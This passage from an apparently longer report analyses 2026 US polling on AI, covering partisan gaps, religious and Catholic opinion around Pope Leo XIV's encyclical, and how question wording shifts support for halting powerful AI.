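| Navigator Research, October | More regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
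| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring | Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Much of the variation in the partisan gap depends on how far a question is about the people in charge. Comparing questions within one survey shows this best, because the respondents, panel and date are the same. In Annenberg's spring wave, the parties were 24 points apart on whether government had done too little about AI and 65 points apart on whether Kamala Harris would have regulated it better than Trump. In *Trump and AI*, the gap was 7 points on safety and 36 on Trump's handling of AI.

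Annenberg asked the Harris question about eight subjects, and the gap between the parties was smallest on AI. The gap was 75 or 76 points on the economy, immigration and inflation. Even with both candidates named, voters were slightly less divided by party over AI than over older issues. More than a fifth of each party thought Harris would have done about the same on AI.

A question can remind respondents of Trump's record without mentioning him. Asking whether there is "too little" regulation does this, and asking about "stricter" rules does it less directly. Respondents can say that safety matters more than innovation without criticising anyone. The AI Policy Institute's small partisan gaps, such as 5 points on an "off switch", are on questions like this. Agreement on these questions is also so high that it leaves little room for a large gap between the parties.

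Asking how strongly people feel, by contrast, makes the parties look further apart. Only firmly worried people choose an answer like YouGov's "very serious", and many Republicans seem to be mildly worried. A poll that combines mild and strong worry will show a smaller gap between the parties than one that reports strong worry alone.

None of this explains why AP-NORC found a 22-point partisan gap on the speed of AI's development when YouGov found gaps of 5 to 12 points on nearly the same question. The obvious difference is that AP-NORC recruits its panel at random, while YouGov's members volunteer. Annenberg also used a probability panel and found a 22-point gap. The October poll with the 19-point gap may well have used one too, since Ipsos (2026) describes its KnowledgePanel as probability-based, and a Reuters poll that Ipsos ran in July and August used that panel.

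But probability samples don't always produce wide gaps. Pew's daily-life question had a 1-point gap on a probability panel, Fox News draws voters at random and found 6 points, and YouGov's volunteers were 24 points apart on serious risks. Careless respondents can't account for much either. Suppose a share *b* of each party's respondents named a party at random and clicked through the rest. A true gap of *G* would then appear as

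(1 − *b*)*G*.

Reducing the gap from 22 points to 12 would require *b* to be 45%, which is implausibly high. The pollsters also define party membership differently. YouGov counts people who lean toward a party as independents, while AP-NORC counts them with that party. Leaners tend to be less partisan, so this difference should have made AP-NORC's gap the smaller one.

Chance may account for part of the difference. Given the weighting and approximate party sizes, the margin of error is about 8 points for YouGov's July gap and about 6 for AP-NORC's. A 10-point difference between the two polls is about the most that chance could produce, and the 17-point difference from YouGov's late-May poll is well beyond that.

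The remaining possible explanations are timing and context. AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S." a few weeks before the midterm elections, in a survey that also covered Trump's handling of AI. If respondents saw the Trump question first, they could have had him in mind when they answered this one. Or the parties may really have moved apart on speed during the summer, as the argument about a slowdown became more public. YouGov's three readings can't confirm this, because the gap was 9 points in early May, 5 in late May and 12 in July, and these changes are all within the margin of error. AP-NORC would have to repeat its question to settle the point.

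### Party cues, growing worry or both

The best evidence on change during 2026 comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, because it mostly asked the same people twice. Of 1,330 adults interviewed in February and March, 1,241 answered again in June and July.

| View | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
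| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% |

On each question, the parties moved in the same direction and the gap between them shrank by 2 or 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Still, if leaders were driving their supporters apart, the two groups should have moved in opposite directions, as Pew's respondents did between 2023 and 2025.

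Republican opposition to data centres rose by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. This rise is hard to attribute to party cues, because Trump was promoting data centre construction. The 5-point rise in the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation is less informative, because it is within the margin of error and could partly reflect the White House's turn towards safety tests.

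Annenberg also measured how closely people's answers in spring matched their answers in summer. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Views about AI's impact were about as stable as reports of people's own behaviour, which suggests that most respondents weren't making up an opinion on the spot. Opinions this consistent over four months can still change when a leader speaks.

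Together, the series fit both explanations. Democrats have really become more worried. Most of the increase in Pew's daily-life series came by 2023, under a Democratic president, so that part can't have been a reaction to Trump's government. The later collapse in Democrats' confidence in the US government is mainly partisan. Republicans' decline in concern between 2023 and 2025 fits party cues, but their turn against data centres in 2026 does not. The parties swapped places on general concern, then moved roughly in parallel on regulation and data centres in 2026, with Democrats ahead, so they have not been drifting steadily apart.

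The data cannot show how much of Democrats' worry about AI since 2025 is due to Trump. AI became more capable and more visible while he was promoting it, and Democrats who became alarmed may not know which was the cause. Republican concern could have fallen because of Trump or because more Republicans started using AI and liked it.

Changes in who identifies as Republican could also explain part of the fall. If a tenth of the Republicans in Pew's 2025 survey were newcomers and only 30% of them were concerned, the party's figure would have fallen from 59% to about 56% even if no one had changed their mind. But such newcomers would have had to make up nearly a third of the party to explain the whole 9-point fall, so some Republicans almost certainly did become less worried. Pew interviews members of its panel repeatedly, so it could measure how many by following the people who were Republicans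 in both years.

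## Whether evangelicals and frequent churchgoers are more worried

Republicans and Democrats differed little in how much they worried about AI in general in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey. Religion might matter more, because AI programs now help to write sermons and answer questions about God, which gives believers another reason to worry. The two main surveys of religious Americans seem to conflict. In September 2025 Lifeway Research found that most Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on their religion, especially those with evangelical beliefs. Two months later Barna found practising Christians more optimistic about AI than the public.

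### What Lifeway and Barna asked

Lifeway Research asked its 1,200 Protestant churchgoers whether they agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity." Sixty-one per cent agreed, about half of them strongly, and 28% disagreed. Most churchgoers with evangelical beliefs agreed (67%), as did a smaller majority of the rest (55%). The two groups must have been about equal in size for these figures to average 61%, so the 12-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 6 points after weighting and is probably real.

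Baptists (62%) and Presbyterian or Reformed churchgoers (64%) were more likely to be concerned than Methodists (48%). Frequency of attendance mattered less. People who attend one to three times a month were more likely to disagree with the statement (31%) than those who attend more often (26%), but Lifeway reported no significant difference in how many agreed.

Churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were also more cautious about pastors using AI. Forty per cent saw nothing wrong with a pastor using it to help prepare a sermon, compared with 49% of other churchgoers. Churchgoers overall were evenly split on whether they would value a sermon about applying biblical principles to AI, with 42% agreeing and 43% disagreeing, though about half of those under 50 would value one.

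Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* drew on a survey of 1,514 adults of any religion or none. It compared practising Christians with all adults, a group that includes them, so the published gaps understate how far practising Christians differ from everyone else. If practising Christians make up 24% of adults, as Barna found in other research, we can use the published figures to estimate how the other 76% answered. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports the answers to the table's two questions about religion, which come from the same survey.

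| View | Practising Christians | All adults | Everyone else (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is making the world a better place | 62% | 53% | 50% |
| AI is improving my life | 66% | 53% | 49% |
| AI is a threat | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture | 83% | 74% | 71% |
| AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's | 34% | 30% | 29% |

These figures resolve most of the apparent conflict with Lifeway's findings. Practising Christians were about 12 points more likely than everyone else to say that AI improves the world, and also about 12 points more likely to worry that it would misinterpret scripture. Lifeway found concern when it asked about harm to Christianity, whereas the optimism in Barna's first article came from asking about AI in general. Lifeway also compared churchgoers with one another, while Barna compared them with the whole country.

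Barna also asked about specifically religious worries. Among practising Christians, 73% were concerned about people losing their faith because of AI, 72% about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, and 65% about AI beginning to act as a replacement for God. Yet 48% would trust AI to help them grow spiritually, and Barna reports that roughly four in ten say it has already helped with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth.

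Barna concludes that the same people see both promise and danger in AI. At least 19% must hold both views, since 62% say AI improves the world and 57% call it a threat. Barna also combined several answers into scores for opportunity and risk, and 19% of practising Christians scored high on both, compared with 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith. But the cut-off for a high score must have been strict, because only 38% of Gen Z, the most worried generation, counted as "high risk", although 57% of adults called AI a threat.

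Careless answers could explain part of this pattern. Barna surveyed people online and filled quotas for age, sex, race and other traits, which usually means a panel of volunteers. Someone who agrees with every statement could pass Barna's test for a practising Christian, then agree both that AI improves the world and that it creates more problems than it solves. But they would also have agreed that AI is a threat, and practising Christians were no more likely than anyone else to do that, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

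Neither survey measured fear of catastrophe or support for a law. A respondent who calls AI "a threat" could be thinking of human extinction, a lost job or a child's homework. Concern about AI's influence on Christianity is even weaker evidence of support for regulation, because a believer who worries about chatbots misreading the Bible might want guidance from a pastor, not government involvement. Scott McConnell, who runs Lifeway Research, also attributes some of the concern to instinctive caution about anything new, according to Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026).

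### The reversal since 2024

Before these surveys, the best-known finding was that devout Christians were more sceptical of AI than other Americans. It came from the American Bible Society, which publishes and promotes the Bible and surveys Americans about it every year. Its *New Study Indicates More Fear than Hope in Regard to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described practising Christians as "even more concerned about AI than the general public". The January 2024 survey asked 2,506 adults to rate statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Christian Today's *Practising Christians more sceptical of artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the average scores.

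| Statement | Practising Christians | Non-practising Christians | Non-Christians |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am optimistic about AI's future benefits | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| The bad that may result from AI outweighs the good | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| AI will increase unemployment | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Using AI goes against biblical teaching | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The differences were modest but consistent, and they extended to unemployment, which is not a religious concern. Devout Christians therefore seem to have been warier of AI in general in early 2024, as well as of its effect on religion.

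Two years later, the American Bible Society found the opposite on general optimism. In January 2026 it surveyed 2,649 adults through NORC's probability panel. "Scripture engaged" Americans were now more optimistic about the benefits of using AI than other adults, according to *New Data* (2026), an article by the Christian radio network K-LOVE. The label covers people who read the Bible outside church at least three or four times a year and score highly on 14 questions about its influence on their lives. In 2024 their average optimism had been 2.5, compared with 2.8 for all adults. K-LOVE does not give the size of the new gap, but its direction matches Barna's result. Because the panel was randomly recruited, careless answers are a less likely explanation for both results.

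One possible reason for the reversal is that believers started using AI. By 2026, 32% of the Scripture engaged used it at least monthly to gain biblical insights, while 81% of all AI users never used it for this. People tend to think better of tools they use, though people who already liked AI may also have been the first to try it.

Party could be another reason. Churchgoers are disproportionately Republican, and Pew found that concern about AI fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 5 points among Democrats between 2023 and 2025. In an April 2026 poll by Marquette Law School (2026), people who attend services once a week preferred the Republican candidate for Congress by 54% to 35%, while those who never attend preferred the Democrat by 55% to 26%. If each party's supporters in these groups changed as Pew found, concern would have fallen about 3 points among weekly churchgoers and risen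 less than half a point among people who never attend. Party alone could therefore have moved churchgoers 3 or 4 points towards optimism relative to the least religious, even if their religious views of AI had not changed.

### How age can create a false link

A survey can show a link between religion and worry even if religion has no effect at all, because religious people differ from others in age, sex and much else. Barna's results by generation make a good illustration. The share of adults with a "high risk" view of AI was 38% in Gen Z, 34% among Millennials, 17% in Gen X and 6% among Boomers. Suppose that religion makes no difference to these figures, and that a group of churchgoers is older than a group of people who never attend. (The age mixes below are invented.)

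| Generation | Share with a "high risk" view | Churchgoers | Never attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 38% | 10% | 25% |
| Millennials | 34% | 20% | 30% |
| Gen X | 17% | 30% | 30% |
| Boomers | 6% | 40% | 15% |
| **Whole group with a "high risk" view** | | **18%** | **26%** |

A pollster who compared only the totals would report that churchgoers are 8 points less worried, even though churchgoers and non-churchgoers of the same generation are equally worried. Pollsters can avoid this error by comparing people of the same age or by using regression, a statistical method that estimates how religion relates to worry while holding age and other traits constant.

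Sex tends to have the opposite effect, since women attend church more than men and worry more about AI. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults, 51% of women and 45% of men thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. If women made up 60% of churchgoers and 45% of everyone else, this difference would make churchgoers look about 1 point more worried.

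Neither age nor sex is likely to explain Lifeway's 12-point gap between churchgoers with and without evangelical beliefs. Men were only 6 points more likely than women to disagree that they were concerned, and people aged 30 to 49 were 10 points more likely to disagree than those aged 65 and over. Sex or age would produce gaps that large only if one group were all men and the other all women, or one were all aged 30 to 49 and the other all 65 and over. Party probably doesn't explain it either, because Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI that summer.

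### Studies that hold party constant

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) is the most useful study for separating religion from party. In May 2024, 1,330 American adults rated, from 1 to 7, how religious they were and how concerned they were about eight possible results of AI. These included faked election photos, scams, job loss and robots becoming conscious, but nothing about religion. The regression controlled for party, sex, race, education, income, use of AI and several attitudes to science and innovation.

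| Comparison, other traits held constant | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most religious against least religious | +0.48 | −0.06 |
| Women against men | +0.27 | −0.36 |
| Republicans against people in neither party | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Democrats against people in neither party | −0.01 | +0.05 |

(The first row multiplies the published coefficients, 0.08 and −0.01, by the six steps between the ends of the religiosity scale.)

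The most religious people were more concerned than the least religious, by about half the gap between "moderately concerned" and "concerned" on the survey's scale. Party made almost no difference. But religious people were no less supportive of developing AI (the estimate, −0.06, is indistinguishable from zero), whereas women were both more concerned and less supportive. Religious concern in this survey therefore looks more like unease about particular uses of AI than opposition to the technology.

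The regression could understate religion's importance for two reasons. It left out age, which would hide some of religion's link with worry if religious people are older and older people worry less. It also controlled for trust in science, which would remove part of religion's effect if religion makes some people distrust science and that distrust makes them worry about AI. The survey dates from the period when the American Bible Society was finding devout Christians less optimistic, so the result might differ now.

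A more recent article, *God or the Machine?* (2026), also links religion to negative views of AI. Its first survey, of 1,021 Chileans, looked at anxiety about AI. The second looked at whether 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat, and at possible explanations for the link, including the belief that God created humans in his own image and an aversion to "playing God". The article concludes that moral attitudes to interfering with nature may play a part. Everyone in the American sample was religious, so the result shows a difference between more and less religious believers but doesn't show how either group compares with atheists.

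Worries of this kind are common, but it is unclear how much religion has to do with them. In the Wisconsin survey, 59% at least somewhat agreed that AI would cross boundaries that should not be crossed, and 29% that humanity should not have the power to create it. Eom and colleagues break down some of their results by party, age, sex, education and income, but not by religion.

Religious people also seem more willing to ask AI for moral advice. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies of about 350 Americans each, run in March and September 2025. Participants said how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot. The correlation between religious practice and seeking advice was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second. It remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status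 and politics, but they did not control for sex.

The main explanation Zheng and colleagues found was that religious people seek more moral advice in general. When they controlled for how often people consulted 13 other non-religious sources, the link between being religious and asking chatbots for moral advice shrank by 81% in the first study and 66% in the second. People who are used to asking for guidance may simply be asking chatbots too. However, some of the link could be a survey artefact, because people who pick high numbers on every scale would produce the same pattern.

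Exposure to AI could also affect how religious people are. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about advances in AI or in other sciences, and found that reading about AI lowered religious conviction. They expected the effect to be temporary. But if years of contact with AI make people both less religious and less worried, religion and worry would be correlated even if religion didn't cause the worry.

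### Experiments on thinking about God

Karataş and Cutright (2023) ran eight experiments with 2,462 people to test whether thinking about God makes people more willing to take advice from AI, a narrow causal question that surveys can't settle. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* reported that it does. The researchers prompted some participants to think about God and then measured participants' openness to AI recommendations on matters such as films, investment funds and dental treatment. One experiment had people write about what God meant to them. Another played religious or secular music in a dentist's waiting room, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*.

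Most people prefer human advice to a machine's. Karataş and Cutright argued that thinking about God weakens this preference because it makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes. They reported a similar pattern in the use of automated financial advisers across 21 countries. Cutright said that more religious areas might be good places for companies to introduce AI recommendations.

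The main result did not hold up when other researchers repeated five online experiments, closely following the original procedures (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024, *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*). FORRT's entry in a public record of replications, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, classes the replication as failed and lists effects (as correlations) of 0.03 or less for the first four experiments. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a tenth of 1% of the variation in people's answers. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so those results are untested but now less credible.

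Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggested that the size of the effect might depend on how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Both are plausible, but an effect that depends on careful participants with particular views would be a poor guide to churchgoers in general. The original result was about accepting AI recommendations for a film or a dental filling, so even if the result held, it would not show that religious voters trust AI companies or oppose regulating them.

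### What religion adds once party is known

Churchgoers' party loyalties matter most on questions where Republicans and Democrats disagree. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Suppose weekly churchgoers and people who never attend divide between the parties as they did in the Marquette poll, and that 65% of people who chose neither party hold this view. If religion itself made no difference, the expected shares would be

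weekly churchgoers: 0.35 × 76 + 0.54 × 54 + 0.11 × 65 ≈ 63%

people who never attend: 0.55 × 76 + 0.26 × 54 + 0.19 × 65 ≈ 68%.

Churchgoers would therefore look about 5 points less worried just because more of them are Republicans. If a poll found the two groups equally worried, that would suggest religion was adding about 5 points of worry.

One study suggests that religion and right-wing politics are linked to opposite views on regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed the public and AI researchers about hypothetical AI systems that have experiences of their own, such as feelings. Among the public, more religious people were more supportive of regulating such systems now and of banning them, with age, sex, politics and use of AI held constant. People further to the right were less supportive of regulation now and more supportive of governments doing nothing.

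That finding may not apply to other AI rules. Rules on machines with feelings raise questions about souls and creation that rules on chatbots or dangerous software do not. The pattern was also different among the AI researchers, as the more religious ones were more likely to want governments to encourage machines with feelings.

A direct test would compare Republicans who attend church every week with Republicans who never do. By the Marquette figures, only about 7% of adults never attend services and prefer a Republican candidate. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 390 of them, which requires a sample of about 5,500 adults. Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults was nearly that large.

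On current evidence, religion adds a good deal of worry about AI's effect on faith and, at least in 2024, a little worry about AI in general. Newer surveys from Barna and the American Bible Society find that devout Christians are now more optimistic than others about AI's benefits, but neither separates the effect of religion from that of party. None of this research shows that evangelicals or frequent churchgoers are more afraid of an AI catastrophe, or more willing to support general AI regulation, than other people who vote the same way.

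## What American Catholics think, before and after the pope's encyclical

On May 25, 2026, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, subtitled "On Safeguarding the Human Person in the Time of Artificial Intelligence". It is his first encyclical, a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. Pollsters could compare Catholics' views on AI before and after the release. No poll published so far appears to have done so, although several have measured how much Catholics like the pope.

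### What Leo asks of governments and AI builders

Leo does not reject AI. Terry Poplava runs the Catholic business of ACS Technologies, which sells software to churches. Poplava's *What Catholics Have Told Us About AI* (2026) quotes the encyclical as saying that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral" either, because the people who design, fund, regulate and use it shape its character. Governments therefore share responsibility for AI with the companies that build it. Leo wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from military, economic and cognitive competition and to reject the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern.

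This conflicts with the argument that the United States must win an AI race against China. But the principles are broad, and a Catholic could accept all of them and still doubt that a federal licence for powerful models would help.

Archbishop Paul Coakley, president of the US bishops' conference, welcomed the encyclical "with gratitude and praise" (USCCB, *Archbishop Coakley Welcomes Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*). Catholic policy experts told Flores (2026, *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*) that it was shaping conversations about AI and could help lead to rules on children's online safety and worker protections. These reactions may not reflect the views of lay Catholics.

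### Catholic opinion before the encyclical

The clearest earlier figure comes from the April 2026 Fox News poll, in which 52% of Catholics and 43% of all voters had a favourable opinion of AI. If Catholics were a fifth of the sample, about 41% of other voters were favourable, 11 points fewer than Catholics. The margin of error on that gap is about 10 points after allowing for weighting, so Catholics probably liked AI more than other voters, but perhaps only slightly. Party is unlikely to explain the gap, because Catholics divide fairly evenly between the parties but were about as favourable to AI as Republicans (53%).

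In March, ACS Technologies surveyed 1,500 Americans on a narrower topic, the use of AI in local churches. About 315 of them (21%) were Catholic. Respondents rated how acceptable various uses were on a scale from 1 to 5. *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) reports that Catholics were most receptive to uses that help parish staff with communication, administration and analysing information. Support fell when AI appeared to replace human relationships. The announcement gives no percentages for Catholics' answers, so readers can't tell how large these differences were.

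ACS also asked who was most likely to lie. Respondents of all faiths rated AI as less likely to lie than politicians, lawyers, news anchors and social media influencers. This is weak evidence of trust in AI, because many people already distrust those groups, and because someone could think that a chatbot often gets things wrong without intending to deceive.

The company has a commercial interest in the subject. Poplava mentions a diocese that used ACS's AI function to find parishioners who support more than one parish. Neither the announcement nor Poplava's article reports any question about government regulation or dangerous AI systems. Catholics who are happy for AI to draft the parish newsletter might still want strict federal rules.

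ACS concludes that many Catholics "already share" Leo's conviction that AI should serve people and not replace them. If so, a poll taken after May that found Catholics agreeing with the encyclical would not show that Leo had persuaded them.

### Polls taken after the encyclical

Pew Research Center surveyed 9,750 adults, including 1,848 Catholics, from 26 May to 1 June, starting the day after the encyclical came out. The results it published on Catholics are about Leo and Trump and do not cover AI.

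In a poll with The Economist from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov showed Americans two of Leo's statements about AI without his name, much as the Institute for Family Studies had done with another. Eighty-three per cent agreed that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and 61% agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they do not abandon their capacity for relationship and love. Sixty-five per cent agreed with a statement by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine.

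People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates. YouGov infers that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy. That seems right, but respondents didn't know the ideas were his, so their answers don't measure his influence. YouGov's article doesn't include separate figures for Catholics.

Later polls have mostly reported views on AI by party. In September, Scanlon (2026) reviewed several of them in *Washington Letter* for the Catholic agency OSV News, citing national results such as CNN's finding that 71% of Americans think the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI.

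National totals show no jump in worry after May. In the YouGov poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 71% on a similar question three weeks earlier. In Pew Research Center's series on AI in daily life, the share more concerned than excited rose by only 2 points in the year to June 2026. Catholic opinion could still have changed without moving these totals much, because Catholics are about a fifth of adults. If only Catholics had changed their minds, Pew's 2-point rise would mean a rise of about 10 points among them.

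### What a before-and-after comparison would need

A proper test would put the same question to Catholics before and after 25 May and do the same for everyone else. The comparison with non-Catholics matters because opinion was already moving. The warmer attitudes that K-LOVE reported came from an American Bible Society survey, and Christianity Daily's *48% of Americans Say They’ve Read Half the Bible or More* (2026) dates its interviews to 8–27 January, four months before the encyclical. Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the shares of Catholics who were concerned before and after, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ the shares of non-Catholics. The estimated effect is

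(*C*₂ − *C*₁) − (*N*₂ − *N*₁).

If concern rose from 50% to 55% among Catholics and from 50% to 52% among others, the encyclical could account for at most 3 points, assuming that nothing else affected Catholics differently. That assumption is doubtful for 2026, because Leo and Trump quarrelled publicly in April, which may have changed some Catholics' view of Trump's policies. It would help to compare Catholics with non-Catholics of the same party, and Catholics who go to Mass every week with those who rarely go, since weekly attenders are more likely to have heard a priest discuss the encyclical.

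Pew's daily-life question would be suitable because Pew worded it identically in June 2025 and June 2026. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, probably including about 660 Catholics. With two separate samples of that size, the estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 6 points before weighting, so the comparison would miss a small effect. Interviewing the same people twice would give a more precise estimate. If their answers were as stable as those in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, where the correlation between waves was 0.64, the margin would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, reducing it to a little under 4 points.

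### Liking the pope and agreeing with him

*Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) reports that 78% of US Catholics had a favourable view of Leo in the Pew survey. This isn't evidence that they approved of the encyclical, because 84% had viewed him favourably in August 2025, long before he published it. Among Americans of all religions, favourable views of Leo outnumbered unfavourable ones by 37 points in the Economist/YouGov poll, which OSV News reported under a headline that mentioned the encyclical. He was already popular with this wider public in April, when the lead was 32 points.

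Catholics often disagree with a pope they like. In December 2025 the Catholic broadcaster EWTN News and RealClear Opinion Research polled 1,000 Catholic voters. Seventy per cent had a favourable opinion of Pope Leo and 4% an unfavourable one, according to National Catholic Register's *EWTN News Poll* (2025). Yet 54% supported the mass detention and deportation of illegal immigrants, Zeale News reported. Leo had already criticised mass deportation several times, according to RealClearReligion's *Catholic Voters Still Back Trump, EWTN News/RealClear Poll Finds* (2025). At least 24% of these voters therefore both liked the pope and supported the policy (70 + 54 − 100).

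Devout Catholics do not always agree with Leo, even though they tend to view him favourably. In Pew's survey, 85% of Catholics who attend Mass weekly viewed him favourably, compared with 73% of those who seldom or never go. But in a CBS News poll in April, weekly churchgoers split evenly on US military action against Iran, which Leo opposed, while Catholics as a whole disapproved by 56% to 44%. Politics probably explains the difference, since 58% of the weekly churchgoers approved of Trump's performance, compared with 42% of other Catholics, according to Zeale News (2026).

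That same month YouGov (2026) showed Americans three of Leo's remarks on the war, including an appeal for diplomacy and a warning that threats and weapons do not build peace. More Republicans agreed than disagreed with each. But when asked whom they agreed with more about the war, Republicans chose Trump and Vice President JD Vance over Leo by 66% to 10%. Similarly, a Republican may accept that AI should serve humanity and then side with Trump on a particular AI bill.

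However, there is some evidence that Leo has influenced Catholics' political views. *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics*, an analysis by PRRI, a nonprofit that studies religion and politics, found that 63% of Catholics who like Leo disapproved of Trump's handling of immigration, against 42% of those who dislike him. On Iran the figures were 71% and 49%. Leo may have persuaded some of these people. But he criticised Trump's policies, so Catholics who already opposed Trump had good reason to like Leo more, and Trump's supporters had reason to like Leo less. That would produce the same pattern without any persuasion.

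### How Catholics divide over Leo by party

Two pollsters have followed the partisan gap among Catholics, and their results line up well.

| Poll | Pope | Catholic Republicans favourable | Catholic Democrats favourable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, reported by PRRI | Francis | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| Pew, August 2025 | Leo | 84% | 89% | 5 |
| PRRI, May 2026 | Leo | 67% | 79% | 12 |
| Pew, May–June 2026 | Leo | 72% | 84% | 12 |

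Unfavourable views changed more. In Pew's surveys they rose from 6% to 22% among Catholic Republicans and from 2% to 5% among Catholic Democrats. The dispute over Iran came between the two surveys. Leo blamed the war on leaders' "delusion of omnipotence", and Trump called the pope weak on crime. The dispute is the most obvious explanation, though Smith notes that in Pope Francis's later years, Republicans also liked him less than Democrats did.

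The encyclical seems to have made little immediate difference to the gap between Catholic Democrats and Catholic Republicans. PRRI (2026) interviewed people on 1–18 May, before the encyclical's release, and Pew began just after. Both found Democrats 12 points more favourable.

### White and Hispanic Catholics

White Catholics are more likely than Hispanic Catholics to view Leo favourably, by 80% to 75% in Pew's survey and by 75% to 64% in PRRI's. Much of the gap is because more Hispanic Catholics have never heard of him (15% against 4% in Pew's survey). Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 89% of Hispanic Catholics and 84% of white Catholics were favourable.

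White and Hispanic Catholics differ much more over Trump. PRRI found that 46% of white Catholics viewed him favourably, compared with 23% of Hispanic Catholics. White Catholics are therefore more likely to feel torn if the pope and the president disagree about AI. For Hispanic Catholics, the main obstacle may be that the pope's message doesn't reach them. None of the figures on Catholics' views of AI separates the two groups, so it is unclear whether the Fox News result holds for both.

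### Leo's influence on Republican Catholics

Republican Catholics mostly like Leo, but they like Trump more. In an April YouGov poll, Leo's net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable views) among them was +15, and Trump's was +71. Leo's score was much higher, at +50, when calculated from Pew's figures six weeks later. The two polls may differ partly because YouGov's followed a week of open conflict between the two men, and because YouGov, unlike Pew, does not count people who only lean Republican as Republicans. YouGov's sample of Catholic Republicans was also probably small.

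Answers to Pew's questions about the quarrel between Trump and Leo suggest that many Catholic Republicans would rather not take sides. Twenty-eight per cent of the group said only that Leo had been too critical of Trump, 21% said only that Trump had been too critical of Leo, and 11% said both had. The remaining 40% faulted neither man or gave no view. Leo is most likely to influence this 40% on subjects where Trump has not told them the pope is wrong.

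AI may be such a subject for now, since fewer than half of Republicans knew in September that Trump put innovation first. Religious conservatives can also object to what Trump does when it offends their faith. After he posted an AI-generated picture of himself in robes healing a sick man, 67% of conservatives who attend services weekly disliked or hated it, compared with 48% of those who seldom or never attend. But most decisions about AI policy are less obviously linked to faith than that picture was.

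Campaigners could find that Leo's words persuade Republicans more than his name does. In YouGov's April poll, MAGA Republicans of all religions viewed him unfavourably by a net 27 points, while other Republicans viewed him favourably by a net 14. PRRI found that only 41% of white evangelical Protestants viewed him favourably.

Even if Leo persuaded many Republican Catholics, the effect would be hard to detect in ordinary polls. Ryan Burge, a political scientist who studies religion, told OSV News that Catholics are roughly 21% of the Republican electorate. If the encyclical raised support for AI regulation among them by 10 points, support among all Republicans would rise by about 2 points.

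## Support for halting superintelligence and how wording changes it

Changing a poll question can shift support by far more than the 2-point rise among Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute poll, support for the temporary ban on more powerful AI fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory safety standards. Whether conservatives seem to want superintelligence stopped therefore depends heavily on the alternatives offered, and also on which systems the halt would cover and how long it would last.

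### The pause polls of 2023

Pollsters began asking about a halt in spring 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research. YouGov tried three wordings and found 58% to 61% support. Rethink Priorities, a research group, then put a more neutral version to 2,444 adults. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than a thousand. Rethink Priorities also included a short argument from leaders who disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed and most of the rest neutral. The two polls also used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

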